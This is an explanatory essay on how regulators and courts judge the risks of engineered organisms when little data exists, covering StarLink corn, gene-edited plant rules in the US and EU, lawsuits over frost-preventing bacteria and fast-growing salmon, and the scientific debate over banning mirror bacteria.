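StarLink corn shows that likeness to a known organism is not always enough to replace new tests. The EPA had approved the corn only for animals, but it reached human food. Its toxin, Cry9C, belonged to the same broad family as the toxins in other Bt crops but lacked their long record of use in sprays. The safety of those toxins was weak evidence that Cry9C was safe, because a small difference between two proteins can determine whether one of them causes an allergy.

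Even for the familiar toxins, the sprays were not fully comparable to the crops. A sprayed toxin breaks down quickly in the environment, while a Bt plant keeps making it in its tissues. People who had eaten sprayed vegetables for years without harm might have eaten less of the toxin than they would in Bt corn.

Murphy and Krimsky explain that the EPA also looked for similarities to known allergens, which tend to resist heat, acid and digestive enzymes and may have carbohydrates attached. Cry9C resisted simulated digestion, which removed one of the main reasons for thinking that it was not an allergen. This did not prove that it was one, since many harmless proteins also survive digestion.

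Each of these comparisons concerned one respect in which Cry9C might resemble something known. Knowing that it was a Bt toxin gave some indication of which insects it might kill, but very little of how people's immune systems would respond to it.

### Traits or techniques?

Defenders of the argument from likeness say that a plant's risk depends on its traits, not on the method used to produce them. Henry Miller, a longstanding critic of biotechnology regulation, makes this case in *Tales of Woe* (2019). He relies partly on a 1989 National Research Council report, which concluded that crops modified by molecular methods should pose risks no different from those of conventionally bred crops "for similar traits". The report also noted that breeders who cross plants transfer an unpredictable number of genes, while genetic engineers can define exactly what they add. Miller argues that strict rules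 for engineered plants alone keep universities and small companies out. He cites a survey that put the average cost of bringing a new trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory testing and registration.

The phrase "for similar traits" limits when regulators can rely on experience with conventional crops. If breeders have already produced a herbicide-tolerant crop, regulators can use its record to assess an engineered one. No breeder had ever produced corn with Cry9C, so regulators had no conventional crop with that trait to learn from.

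The National Research Council's 2002 committee agreed that engineered crops as a group pose no new categories of environmental hazard. But it found that particular engineered or conventional crops can pose unique hazards, and that there are good arguments for regulating all engineered crops. It wanted a quick way to screen every engineered plant and pick out those that need closer study. On this view, reviewers still have to check that an engineered crop is like a conventional one, but that likeness can shorten the review.

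### Gene-edited plants in American law

With gene editing, a developer can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. A breeder might have produced the same plant by crossing, or by exposing seeds to chemicals or radiation and selecting useful mutants. If regulators do not review the bred plant, it seems inconsistent to review the edited one.

APHIS's older rules relied little on this kind of likeness. From 1987, the agency treated an engineered plant as a possible pest if its developer had used material from a plant pest to make it, as most did at the time. In May 2020 it replaced this approach with a rule exempting plants that conventional breeding could produce. The rule also exempted any plant with the same combination of crop, trait and mechanism of action as one the agency had already found to pose no pest risk. The mechanism of action is the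 biochemical process by which the genetic material produces the trait. Developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt and sell it without prior review, although they routinely asked APHIS to confirm the exemption, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture*.

Farming, food-safety and environmental groups challenged the rule, and on 2 December 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck it down. The court's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) describes how APHIS had changed its position. In 2017 APHIS had also proposed to exempt plants that breeders could have produced, on the grounds that engineered plants as a class pose no greater risk than bred ones. But it acknowledged that the exempt plants were not free of risk, and proposed to keep some power over any that might be pests,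 a safeguard that the 2020 rule dropped.

APHIS also dropped its plan to screen engineered plants for weed risk, although it had said in 2017 that looking only at pest risk was "not sufficient to properly identify all risks". Its separate rules on weeds list plants by botanical group, such as a species or cultivar, so an engineered plant counts as a weed only if its ordinary counterpart does. This assumes that a new trait such as drought tolerance doesn't affect weediness, which a review would need to check.

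ISAAA's *US Court Overturns USDA Ruling on Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024) reports that the court found "significant errors" in how APHIS had handled its authority over weeds and the breeding exemptions. The plaintiffs had argued that the agency acted arbitrarily and broke several federal laws. The judgment therefore concerns the agency's decision-making and is not a scientific finding that edited plants are dangerous. The court did not apply its ruling retroactively. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA reverts to pre 2020 regulatory framework for genetically engineered organisms* reports that APHIS had already exempted at least 99 plants, and that it confirmed its earlier decisions remained valid.

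APHIS then went back to its older rules. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the agency planned an interim replacement that year. In May, APHIS asked for public comment on other ways to regulate engineered organisms. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the agency said its reviews "have not revealed a materially different or distinct set of risks" from those of conventional plants. This argument from familiarity covers only the pest risks that APHIS was reviewing.

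The EPA had already become more cautious about a similar exemption. In 1994 it proposed to exempt engineered plants that make their own pesticide if the added genes came from plants they could breed with, because people and wildlife would not encounter a new substance. In 2001 it exempted conventionally bred plants that make their own pesticide but asked for more comment on engineered ones.

### Europe's two categories

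A new European Union law uses likeness to conventional plants to decide which plants made with new genomic techniques, such as gene editing, need a risk assessment. WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026) reports that the European Parliament adopted the rules on 17 June 2026. They divide these plants into two categories. NGT-1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities verify that a plant qualifies, they will treat it like a conventional one. NGT-2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which still need a risk assessment and authorisation. The law takes effect in stages, and Calea Europeană expected in *Noi tehnici genomice* that most of it would apply from mid-2028.

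Verification checks the plant's DNA, not what the plant does. Counting DNA changes is a good way to check whether breeding could have produced the plant, but it is a poor way to measure risk. A single small change can sometimes have a large effect, and a plant with hundreds of changes may grow exactly like its parent.

Parliament partly dealt with this by excluding some traits. A plant engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticidal substances cannot qualify as NGT-1, however small the genetic change, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. Miller's principle that risk follows from traits would support examining such plants more closely. It would also support examining herbicide-tolerant plants from ordinary breeding just as closely, which the new category does not require.

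The offspring of an NGT-1 plant need no further verification, so breeders can use the plant as they would any conventional variety, including by crossing it with others to combine their traits. Argentina allows a narrower exemption for crosses between engineered crops that it has already assessed. It does not repeat the whole assessment, but it checks whether the added genes or their products could interact. For example, if two insecticidal proteins are more toxic together than separately, the developer must test the combination on species that it is not meant to kill.

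## What do courts require of an argument without data?

When someone challenges a decision to release a new organism, American judges ask whether the agency considered the right questions and gave reasons for its answers. They overturn the decision if it was "arbitrary and capricious", but they seldom decide whether the organism is dangerous. The judge who struck down APHIS's rule on gene-edited plants in 2024, for example, did not decide whether the plants were. An agency can pass this test with little or no data on the organism itself, and it can fail despite extensive evidence, as the FDA did over a fast-growing salmon.

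Opponents of a release often rely on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970. It requires a federal agency to write a detailed environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The agency can first write a shorter environmental assessment to find out whether the action would have such an effect. If the assessment supports a finding of no significant impact, the agency does not have to write the full statement. Opponents usually argue that it should have written one.

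### One sentence about drifting bacteria

*Pseudomonas syringae* is a common bacterium that lives on plants and makes ice form on them early. *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms* (Pendorf, 1985) put the cost of frost damage to sensitive crops at $1 billion to $3 billion a year for American agriculture. Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, found that removing one gene stopped the bacterium from causing ice to form early. In September 1982, he and his colleague Nickolas Panopoulos asked to spray the altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans at six sites, hoping they would displace the natural ones.

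The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had to approve the experiment because it funded the university's genetic research. In 1976 NIH had banned all deliberate releases of organisms with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. In 1978 it let its director make exceptions. Its advisory committee recommended the Berkeley experiment by seven votes to five, with two abstentions, after members asked about the number of sites, missing information and possible effects on rainfall. The director postponed his decision. After Lindow and Panopoulos cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee voted 19 to 0 in favour, and the director approved the test in June 1983.

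Three environmental groups and two individuals sued. In May 1984, a week before the spraying was due, a district judge halted the experiment and barred NIH from approving any other release. The government and the university appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985).

The judges found only one sentence in NIH's records on what would happen if the bacteria spread beyond the plot, and it came almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. A reviewer accepted that insects or wind might carry some bacteria to nearby sites, but added that very few living cells would travel and that biological and physical processes would limit their survival.

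The court objected to this statement because NIH had considered how many bacteria would leave the plot but not what those few might do. It did not call the statement false or ask for a measurement to support it. The omission is more serious for a bacterium than for a chemical, because a single cell that finds a suitable place to live can become about a million after 20 divisions. NIH itself had warned, in the impact statement that accompanied its 1976 ban, that an escaped organism might multiply and go on spreading after the experiments had ended.

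The university also argued that its bacteria were similar to natural mutants that do not trigger frost, and to chemically produced mutants that researchers had used without any apparent harm to the environment. The D.C. Circuit was not convinced, because Lindow and Panopoulos had recommended their bacteria as more stable and more competitive than the chemical mutants. A more competitive bacterium should protect crops better, but it is also more likely to establish itself elsewhere, so the lack of apparent harm from less competitive strains is poor evidence that it is safe.

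Declaring the effects unknown would not have solved NIH's problem, because under the regulations a high degree of uncertainty is one of the reasons for writing a full impact statement. The director's formal finding of "no significant risk" did not help either, since he gave no reasons beyond the committee's discussion. The government's lawyers argued that NIH's only fault was failing to put its review in a document with the right title, but the court found fault with the review itself.

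The court kept the Berkeley experiment on hold until NIH wrote an adequate assessment, but lifted the ban on NIH approving other releases. One of the three judges, George MacKinnon, could see why experts would find no risk in releasing organisms much like those already in the field and subject to the same natural controls. But he agreed that NIH should set out all its environmental reasoning in one document, so that a reviewer would not have to search a very long record for it.

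### What happened in the fields

Lindow went back to the laboratory to do the environmental tests that the ruling made necessary. The tests and outside reviews took two years, according to EBSCO's *Genetically Altered Bacteria Are Released into the Environment*. By then the EPA was issuing permits, because it regulates pesticides and the altered bacteria were meant to displace a pest.

Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company in Oakland, had obtained an EPA permit to test similar bacteria under the name Frostban. Environmental groups challenged that permit too, but this time they lost. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in March 1986 that the permit complied with the federal pesticide law, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986).

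Two months later the EPA approved Lindow's test at Tulelake, in far northern California. The university then delayed it to reassure residents and potato farmers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bacterium Test Delayed*. The open-air tests began in April 1987. The Scientist's *Release Also Frees Scientist* reports that hundreds of reporters and protesters watched the company spray a strawberry plot, and that Lindow started work at Tulelake five days later without any demonstrators. Vandals later uprooted about three-quarters of his 4,000 potato plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plants Used in UC’s Genetic Engineering Test Uprooted*. The EPA's permit allowed spraying only when there was no wind, a simple precaution against drift, which NIH had covered in one sentence.

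Researchers also measured the drift directly by spraying an unmodified strain of the bacterium on plots at Tulelake. The number of living cells that landed on plants and soil fell exponentially with distance. Cells sprayed directly onto plants survived more than ten times as well as cells that drifted onto similar plants nearby. These results support NIH's claim that few living cells would travel. They provide little evidence about what an altered strain would do if it settled elsewhere, which was the court's question.

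The public evidence on how the releases went is thin and comes mostly from the people who carried them out. The Los Angeles Times' *2nd Outdoor Test of Altered Bacteria Conducted* reported that the company declared success after a second Frostban test in December 1987, by which it meant that its scientists had finished applying the bacteria. The newspaper's *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* reported that by April 1988 the scientists behind both products were encouraged by their results and wanted lighter monitoring. Lindow complained that simple monitoring of the plot had taken time from other work. MacKinnon's guess that the experiment was safe may well have been right, but two small plots and a short period of observation could not have revealed a rare or slow effect.

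### Salmon on land

AquAdvantage salmon grow to full size in roughly half the usual time. In 2015 the FDA allowed their developer, AquaBounty, to produce eggs on Prince Edward Island in Canada and raise the fish in Panama for sale as food in the United States. The agency reviewed the salmon under its powers over animal drugs, because the legal definition of a drug is broad enough to cover the genetic engineering of an animal. It set several conditions to prevent escape, chiefly that AquaBounty keep the fish in landlocked facilities and not in net pens in the sea.

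A coalition of advocacy and industry groups sued, arguing that the FDA had not properly assessed the danger to wild salmon. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case, *Institute for Fisheries Resources et al v. Burwell et al*, in 2020.

In its environmental assessment, the FDA had said it would estimate the probability of exposure and the probability of harm if exposure occurred. It divided exposure into four steps. Engineered salmon would have to escape, survive in the wild, mate or compete with wild salmon, and establish a lasting population. The judge found that the agency had worked carefully through these steps and gathered a great deal of evidence that the whole sequence was unlikely. The table shows how the agency then dealt with the harm at each step.

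| If the engineered salmon... | Why the FDA expected little harm |
|---|---|
| escaped | They would probably not survive long enough to do damage |
| survived | They would probably not interact with wild salmon |
| interacted with wild salmon | They would probably not establish a population |
| established a population | It gave no adequate analysis |

In each of the first three rows, the FDA answered a question about harm by saying that the next step was improbable. That answer is unavailable at the last step, because no step follows it. The agency had therefore, in effect, estimated the probability of exposure twice and never completed the half of its own risk equation that covers harm.

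The assessment contained one remark about the final step. William Muir, a scientist, expected natural selection to remove the added gene from any established population, which suggested a low probability of harm. Chhabria saw two problems with this. Even if the gene disappeared, wild salmon might have to compete with a new population of fish in the meantime. He also asked how selection could remove the gene unless the engineered fish bred with wild ones. The second objection is a good one because if fish that carry the gene leave fewer descendants, wild salmon that mate with them also leave fewer. The FDA had not discussed either problem.

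### Why an unlikely harm still needs an answer

Chhabria acknowledged that requiring the FDA to work out the consequences might look like a technicality if escape, survival and establishment were each improbable. He answered partly that the FDA itself had said a proper assessment needed to cover both likelihood and consequences. He gave more weight to the number of fish farms that might follow.

In its application, AquaBounty clearly anticipated sending eggs from Prince Edward Island to be raised elsewhere, which made further farms likely. Each new farm adds another chance of escape. Suppose, for illustration, that each facility has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a wild population. Two facilities would have about a 0.2% chance of starting one in ten years, but 50 facilities would have about a 14% chance in 30 years. A probability that looks negligible in the first application may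 therefore stop being negligible as the industry grows.

By contrast, the harm that an established population would do to wild salmon depends little on the number of farms. The FDA could have analysed that harm at the start and used the result for each later application. Instead, it relied on the incomplete assessment when it approved a facility in Indiana, which replaced the Panama facility after AquaBounty closed it. The groups had not challenged the Indiana approval, but Chhabria cited it as proof that an omission in the first assessment can carry over into the next.

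An agency still need not assess every project that might follow. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the claim that the FDA should have formally counted facilities for which nobody had yet applied. In 1985 the D.C. Circuit declined to order an impact statement covering NIH's whole programme of releases, although it told NIH to consider writing one because a series of applications was on its way. Both courts allowed the agency to decide one application at a time, provided that it did not treat the first as if there would be no others.

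The judge wanted the FDA to explain the likely effects of engineered salmon in the wild. The explanation would have to rely largely on theory and on what biologists know about other salmon. He did not ask for observations of engineered salmon in the wild, which the FDA could hardly have obtained without a release of the kind it was trying to prevent. He also left open the possibility that the FDA would again find no significant impact after completing the analysis.

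### One assessment under three laws

In the salmon case, Chhabria judged essentially the same evidence under three laws, which shows how much the result depends on the law a court applies.

Under NEPA, the FDA had to explain convincingly why the effects would be insignificant, while its opponents only had to raise substantial questions about that conclusion. The FDA lost because it had left out what would happen if the organism established a population.

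The Endangered Species Act covers fewer harms but has a lower threshold. An agency must consult the federal wildlife services if its action may affect a protected species, however slightly. Atlantic salmon in the Gulf of Maine are protected. The FDA first said that its approval might affect them, but after prompting from the Fish and Wildlife Service it changed this to "no effect", which removed the need for formal consultation. It had reached that conclusion by 2010, five years before it finished the environmental assessment. The FDA had failed to show that the effects on wild salmon would be insignificant, so it could not show that there would be none, and it lost this claim too.

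The third claim concerned the food and drug law, which requires an animal drug to be safe. The FDA argued that this covered only the treated animal, the person giving the drug and anyone who ate the meat, so the agency could not refuse a drug because of what it might do to wild fish. Chhabria disagreed, because he thought the FDA could surely reject a livestock drug whose manufacture would poison a town's water supply. The FDA still won on this claim because, even under its narrow reading, it had to stop the engineered salmon from breeding with others to keep the product pure, and the same barriers protect wild salmon. The judge doubted that more attention to the environment would have changed the agency's view of whether the containment was adequate.

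An argument that escape is improbable was therefore enough to show that the precautions were adequate, but it did not meet the FDA's legal duty to explain what could happen if they failed.

### Why the salmon stayed on the farm

Chhabria sent the environmental assessment and the endangered-species finding back to the FDA to redo. Courts in his circuit normally cancel a flawed approval in the meantime, but he treated this case as a rare exception and left the approval in force. Courts make this decision by weighing the seriousness of the agency's error against the disruption that cancelling the approval would cause.

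The FDA's work on containment counted in its favour here. It had taken escape seriously, so the short-term danger from the Prince Edward Island and Indiana facilities was low. Cancelling the approval would presumably have forced AquaBounty to destroy its fish. The judge considered this wasteful because the FDA might well be able to correct its analysis. The agency could do the missing work before it decided on any other facilities.

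This remedy matches the evidence fairly well. A strong argument about probability can justify letting a few contained farms keep operating for a while, but it is a weaker basis for letting an industry expand. The D.C. Circuit had less reason to be lenient with NIH in 1985, because the experiment had not begun and its purpose was to release the bacteria outdoors.

### An argument that survived

NIH did better in 1989, when opponents of genetic engineering challenged its revised guidelines for DNA research. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (1989), the court held that NIH did not need to supplement its earlier impact statement because new kinds of experiment had not raised the risks beyond those it had already addressed. The judge applied the same deferential test, under which a court overturns a decision only if it is unreasonable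 in light of the scientific evidence.

Quimbee's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen*, a summary for law students, lists some of NIH's arguments, most of which rest on mechanisms and general principles. NIH argued that cloning cancer-related genes was no riskier than other cloning, and that a fragment of a virus could almost never produce a whole one. It also said that experiments putting HIV into new host cells would not widen the range of hosts at risk, because people could already catch the virus. NIH had also consulted experts and held public hearings before relaxing its rules on cancer-causing viruses.

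NIH's HIV argument addressed the consequences of an accident as well as its likelihood. NIH argued that even if the cells escaped, they would not expose a new species. The argument is incomplete, since an engineered cell might conceivably spread the virus by a new route, but it makes a specific claim that critics can dispute. NIH's argument about mice engineered to develop AIDS was closer to the one that later failed for salmon. It held that safeguards would stop the mice from escaping, so they could not harm anyone outside. However, NIH was defending laboratory research, not a commercial farm, and the court was asking only whether the new work added to risks NIH had already studied.

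### Reasons that an outsider can check

Together, the rulings suggest that American courts will accept an argument in place of data if it covers the consequences of a failure as well as its probability, and if the agency records its reasons where others can examine them. The FDA's 1994 tomato rule would have met the first condition better than its salmon assessment did, because the agency had both calculated that gene transfer was rare and argued that a transferred gene would add almost nothing to the resistance already present in bacteria.

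The second condition prevents an agency from waiting for a lawsuit and then having its lawyers build the argument. The D.C. Circuit refused to supply reasons that NIH had not given when it made its decision. A court can therefore reject a correct conclusion because the agency did not record its reasons. A court can also accept a well-documented calculation that contains a wrong number, because judges who defer to an agency's scientists may not notice the error.

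Judges also depend on others to point out the missing question. NIH had invited public comments on the Berkeley experiment and received none, and the environmental groups raised their objections only in court. The majority heard the objections anyway because of the public importance of the first release. MacKinnon thought the groups should have gone to NIH first. He argued that the agency would probably have answered them, leaving the court with a better record, and that delays from such lawsuits could cripple a promising science. Lindow had planned to start spraying in May 1984 but started almost three years later.

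## Can theory alone justify forbidding an organism?

In the lawsuits over the Berkeley bacteria and the AquAdvantage salmon, judges asked whether an agency had reasoned well enough to allow the organism's use. Scientists have also used reasoning to argue for restraint before anyone had observed harm. In 1975 they agreed to limit experiments with recombinant DNA. Since December 2024 a growing number have called for a complete ban on mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image molecules.

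### The pause over recombinant DNA

In February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss the risks of splicing together genes from different organisms. One fear was that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might give people cancer. Nobody had seen this happen. Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* describes how the scientists stopped, considered the dangers and went back to work under new safety rules. NIH's 1976 guidelines banned deliberate releases and required tighter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous.

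James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, complained that his colleagues were putting off research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". He said he would rather eat grams of *E. coli* K-12 carrying recombinant DNA than be licked by a neighbour's dog. The joke had a serious argument behind it. Biologists had grown K-12 in laboratories for about half a century, and it competes poorly in the human gut. In 1977 participants at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, argued that the strain could not become epidemic. NIH began to relax its ban on releases the following year.

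The argument about K-12 was theoretical, because it covered gene combinations that nobody had yet made. But it drew on long experience with the strain, much as regulators draw on the record of an ordinary crop when they assess a modified one. The argument did not cover other bacteria, or organisms meant to live outdoors, so Lindow still needed special permission for his frost experiment in 1983.

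The 1976 rules also let researchers make many of the organisms they were worried about and study them in sealed laboratories. Researchers have no familiar strain from which to reason about mirror bacteria, and those who want a ban believe that even one specimen in a sealed laboratory would be too dangerous.

### One premise, two conclusions

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Molecules in living things usually have to fit together to work, and a mirror-image molecule fits poorly. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness throughout.

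Mirror life once seemed attractive because it would be separate from natural life. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed it as a self-contained system that would not affect other life. Church later signed the warning against it. Optimists inferred that mirror bacteria could not harm us because mirror and natural molecules barely interact. Pessimists started from the same premise but concluded that our defences could not harm the bacteria. Their concern dates back to at least 1992, when scientists quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* warned that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". Even so, in 2019 a team of American biologists won about $4 million in grants to work towards making them.

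### The argument, link by link

The warning came from 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Most of them say they were sceptical at first. They argue that escaped mirror bacteria could find enough food to grow, that predators would not keep them in check, and that they could enter animals through the small breaks in skin and gut that ordinary bacteria use every day. Immune systems, they argue, would then fail to clear them. They say they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, though they do not predict them. OpenAI later applied the same "cannot rule out" standard to its Astra model.

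The microbiologist Vaughn Cooper, one of the signatories, has since set out the evidence again with a colleague (Cooper and Sweere, 2026, in *Microbial Primer*). The table separates experimental findings from the inferences in the argument.

| Link | Evidence from experiments | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Immune systems would miss it | Mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that alert immune cells, and do not reliably trigger antibodies | A whole living cell would escape as single molecules do |
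| Predators would not control it | A piece of mirror DNA lasted a year in pond water, against a day for ordinary DNA | Viruses and grazing microbes could not destroy living mirror cells |
| It would find enough food | Ordinary *E. coli* can live on nutrients with no handedness, such as glycerol | A mirror version would get enough of them in the wild |
| It would spread | None with mirror organisms | It would behave like an invasive species with few enemies |

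The inference about viruses is the most secure because a virus that attacks bacteria injects its genes and relies on the cell to read them, and a mirror cell's machinery could not read natural DNA. The inference about grazing microbes is less certain. John Glass, another signatory, told Zadeh that worms and plankton might swallow mirror bacteria without being able to break them down, and that nobody knows whether this would kill the worms and plankton.

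The immune link has the most direct evidence, but there are exceptions. The anthrax bacterium has a coat made of mirror-form amino acids. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) note that a vaccine based on this coat produced antibodies, which helped immune cells engulf the bacterium. They doubt that such a response would be enough by itself, because it bypasses the T cells that normally strengthen and direct an attack. According to a sceptical set of slides on the National Academies website, many of the body's antimicrobial molecules work through their positive electric charge, which has little to do with handedness.

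Cooper and Sweere accept that some defences would still work. They say the outcome depends on whether the defences operate in parallel, so that the working ones can partly make up for the rest, or in series, so that one failed step disables everything after it. To suggest how bad the result might be, they cite two inherited disorders that each knock out part of the immune system and kill 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. This analogy probably overstates the danger in one respect. Those patients are fighting germs that have working tools for invading human tissue, whereas a mirror bacterium's tools would mostly fail for the same reason our defences would.

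Cooper and Sweere reply that a bacterium that nothing removes needs no such tools, because its numbers alone could harm the host. The UK government's chief scientific adviser brought British experts together in January 2025. According to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), they said that nobody knows how far the loss of disease-causing ability would offset the escape from immunity.

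### Would mirror bacteria starve?

The most common objection is that a mirror bacterium would struggle to find food. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, argues that we would do badly in a world where every molecule was reversed. Most sugars in nature would be the wrong way round for the bacterium, and it would have to compete for the rest with organisms that can eat both kinds.

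A modelling study, *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), supports him. Its models combine resource competition, metabolic limits and the network of species interactions, and indicate that mirror organisms would struggle to grow and persist under a broad range of conditions. The modellers' confidence in this is less clear, because they write in one version of their abstract that mirror life "faces" severe limitations and in another that it "might face" them.

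Cooper and Sweere agree that mirror bacteria would grow more slowly than natural ones. Their reply is that a population grows whenever births outpace deaths, however slow the births are. A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. In a stable population of ordinary bacteria, births equal deaths. Suppose that a mirror version loses a share *x* of the births because it finds less food, and avoids a share *y* of the deaths because viruses and grazers cannot kill it. Its growth rate is then

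births × (1 − *x*) − deaths × (1 − *y*) = births × (*y* − *x*)

so the population grows only if *y* is greater than *x*. Take a habitat where each ordinary cell divides about once a day. If the mirror version loses 70% of its births but avoids 80% of its deaths, it grows by 10% a day and doubles in about a week. If it avoids only half of its deaths, it shrinks by 20% a day and dies out.

Nobody has measured either share for a mirror bacterium. Both would vary from place to place, so mirror bacteria might fail in most habitats but establish themselves in a few. They might also evolve to use more of the food around them. Ellington is right that the scarcity of food is a strong reason to doubt that they would spread, but it is not enough to show that they wouldn't.

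### A norm without a law

In February 2025 scientists returned to Asilomar, and nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement on mirror life. It said that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks", according to two signatories of the 2024 warning writing in Think Global Health. The two knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating it.

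According to Zadeh, UNESCO then recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board asked scientists to define clear red lines. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) called on public and private funders to commit not to pay for work aimed at creating mirror bacteria. But as of July 2026, governments had not yet set out any policy, according to *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). So far, theory has led to voluntary restraint, which scientists who disagree can ignore and which is therefore easier to obtain than a law.

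The number of institutions involved makes the evidence look broader than it is. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of the 2024 warning, asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject. Cooper's co-author Jolien Sweere works for the fund, and two of the 38 signatories took part in the British meeting. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which the think tank RAND published in July 2026, took the experts' assessment of the danger as its starting point, so it is evidence about how to enforce a ban, not about whether the danger is real.

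Two checks were more independent. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings, according to Cuéllar and colleagues, who include Relman, a signatory of the warning. Imperiale and Casadevall, who did not sign the warning, applied three questions they had developed for dangerous experiments on viruses. They asked whether the research is needed to protect people from a serious threat, whether qualified experts have weighed its risks and benefits, and whether those risks can be reduced. They judged that research on mirror molecules largely passes but research on mirror organisms does not.

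The National Academies workshop in September 2025 was more divided. The Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records 26 presentations and no consensus, which the organisers had not sought. One participant said that significant evidence for judging the threat was missing. Others asked whether mirror organisms could survive outdoors and whether predators would eat them. The original argument depends on the answers to these questions, so a year of meetings had done more to spread the concern than to test it.

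### Tests that need no mirror cell

The British experts concluded that many of the risks of mirror life will remain unknown unless someone creates it. Doing so in a sealed laboratory would reduce the danger but not remove it. Cooper and Sweere cite a study that found about 70 cases between 1975 and 2016 in which human action exposed people to high-risk germs, mostly by accident. An ordinary germ can usually be contained after it escapes, but Kalra and colleagues argue that containing mirror life might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

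Safe experiments can test parts of the argument for the ban without creating the complete organism. Because the argument is a series of dependent steps, an experiment that firmly refuted one step would weaken everything that depends on it. If the question could be settled only by making the complete organism, the condition in the Asilomar statement could never be met and the ban would be permanent.

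Food is a good place to start because the chemistry of an experiment would come out the same if researchers replaced every molecule with its mirror image. An ordinary bacterium surrounded by mirror nutrients therefore faces the same difficulty as a mirror bacterium surrounded by ordinary ones. Cooper and Sweere suggest using this to study how mirror bacteria would fare in the wild. The experiment would give an estimate of *x*, although nobody can supply a whole mirror soil with living mirror competitors. For *y*, ecologists could measure what share of deaths among ordinary bacteria in soil and water is caused by viruses and grazers. If they found many habitats where this share is small, the sceptics' case would be much stronger.

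Researchers can also test the immune link with isolated mirror molecules. Participants at the National Academies workshop proposed exposing animals, or miniature lab-grown tissues, to an agreed set of mirror components. These molecules can't reproduce, so an accident would not start an outbreak. Adamala and colleagues support such work as long as it doesn't produce mirror bacteria or their key precursors.

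A reassuring result would have to be quite strong. An immune response to one mirror protein would not show that an animal could clear a growing population of cells, especially if its defences operate in series. Even if immune systems coped well, mirror bacteria might still disrupt soils and oceans. Results on whether the bacteria could find enough food would matter more, because a bacterium that cannot grow outside the laboratory can do neither kind of harm. Neither side has said what values of *x* and *y* would change its mind, and it would help if both did so before anyone runs the experiments.

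Imperiale and Casadevall suggest that mirror organisms might conceivably already exist, unrecognised, among the estimated 99% of microbes that biologists can't grow with current methods. If so, the rest of life already copes with them. They stress that there is no evidence of this, but a search would be safe.

### The cost of each mistake

Mistakenly banning mirror bacteria would deprive people of any benefits they might have provided, while mistakenly allowing them could cause irreversible damage. Suppose, for illustration, that mirror bacteria would be worth $100 billion and that a catastrophic escape would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. A ban is then better if the chance of a catastrophic escape is above 1 in 1,000. Someone who gave each of the four links in the table an even chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all four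 hold at about 6%. Even if the chance of any escape were only 1 in 50, the combined risk would be about 1 in 800, which is still above the threshold.

Without some limit, this arithmetic could justify any ban, because anyone can imagine a large enough disaster. Critics such as Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, see mirror life as a doomsday scenario that distracts from measurable threats. Someone could have made the same calculation at Asilomar in 1975 to justify banning recombinant DNA. That ban would have deprived the world of much of modern biology, including bacteria that make human insulin, and the danger people feared from K-12 did not appear.

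The case for banning mirror bacteria is stronger than the case for banning recombinant DNA would have been in 1975, mainly because a ban would give up less. Recombinant DNA was a general method with no good substitute. The clearest use for mirror bacteria would be making mirror proteins, which last longer in the body than ordinary ones and could be good drugs. Adamala and colleagues say that chemists can make these molecules without the bacteria. The British experts were less sure, since chemists cannot yet produce some of the most promising ones at scale. Better chemistry could solve that problem, and a ban can be lifted if the tests turn out to be reassuring. Mirror bacteria are also probably at least ten years away, so a ban would give up very little today.

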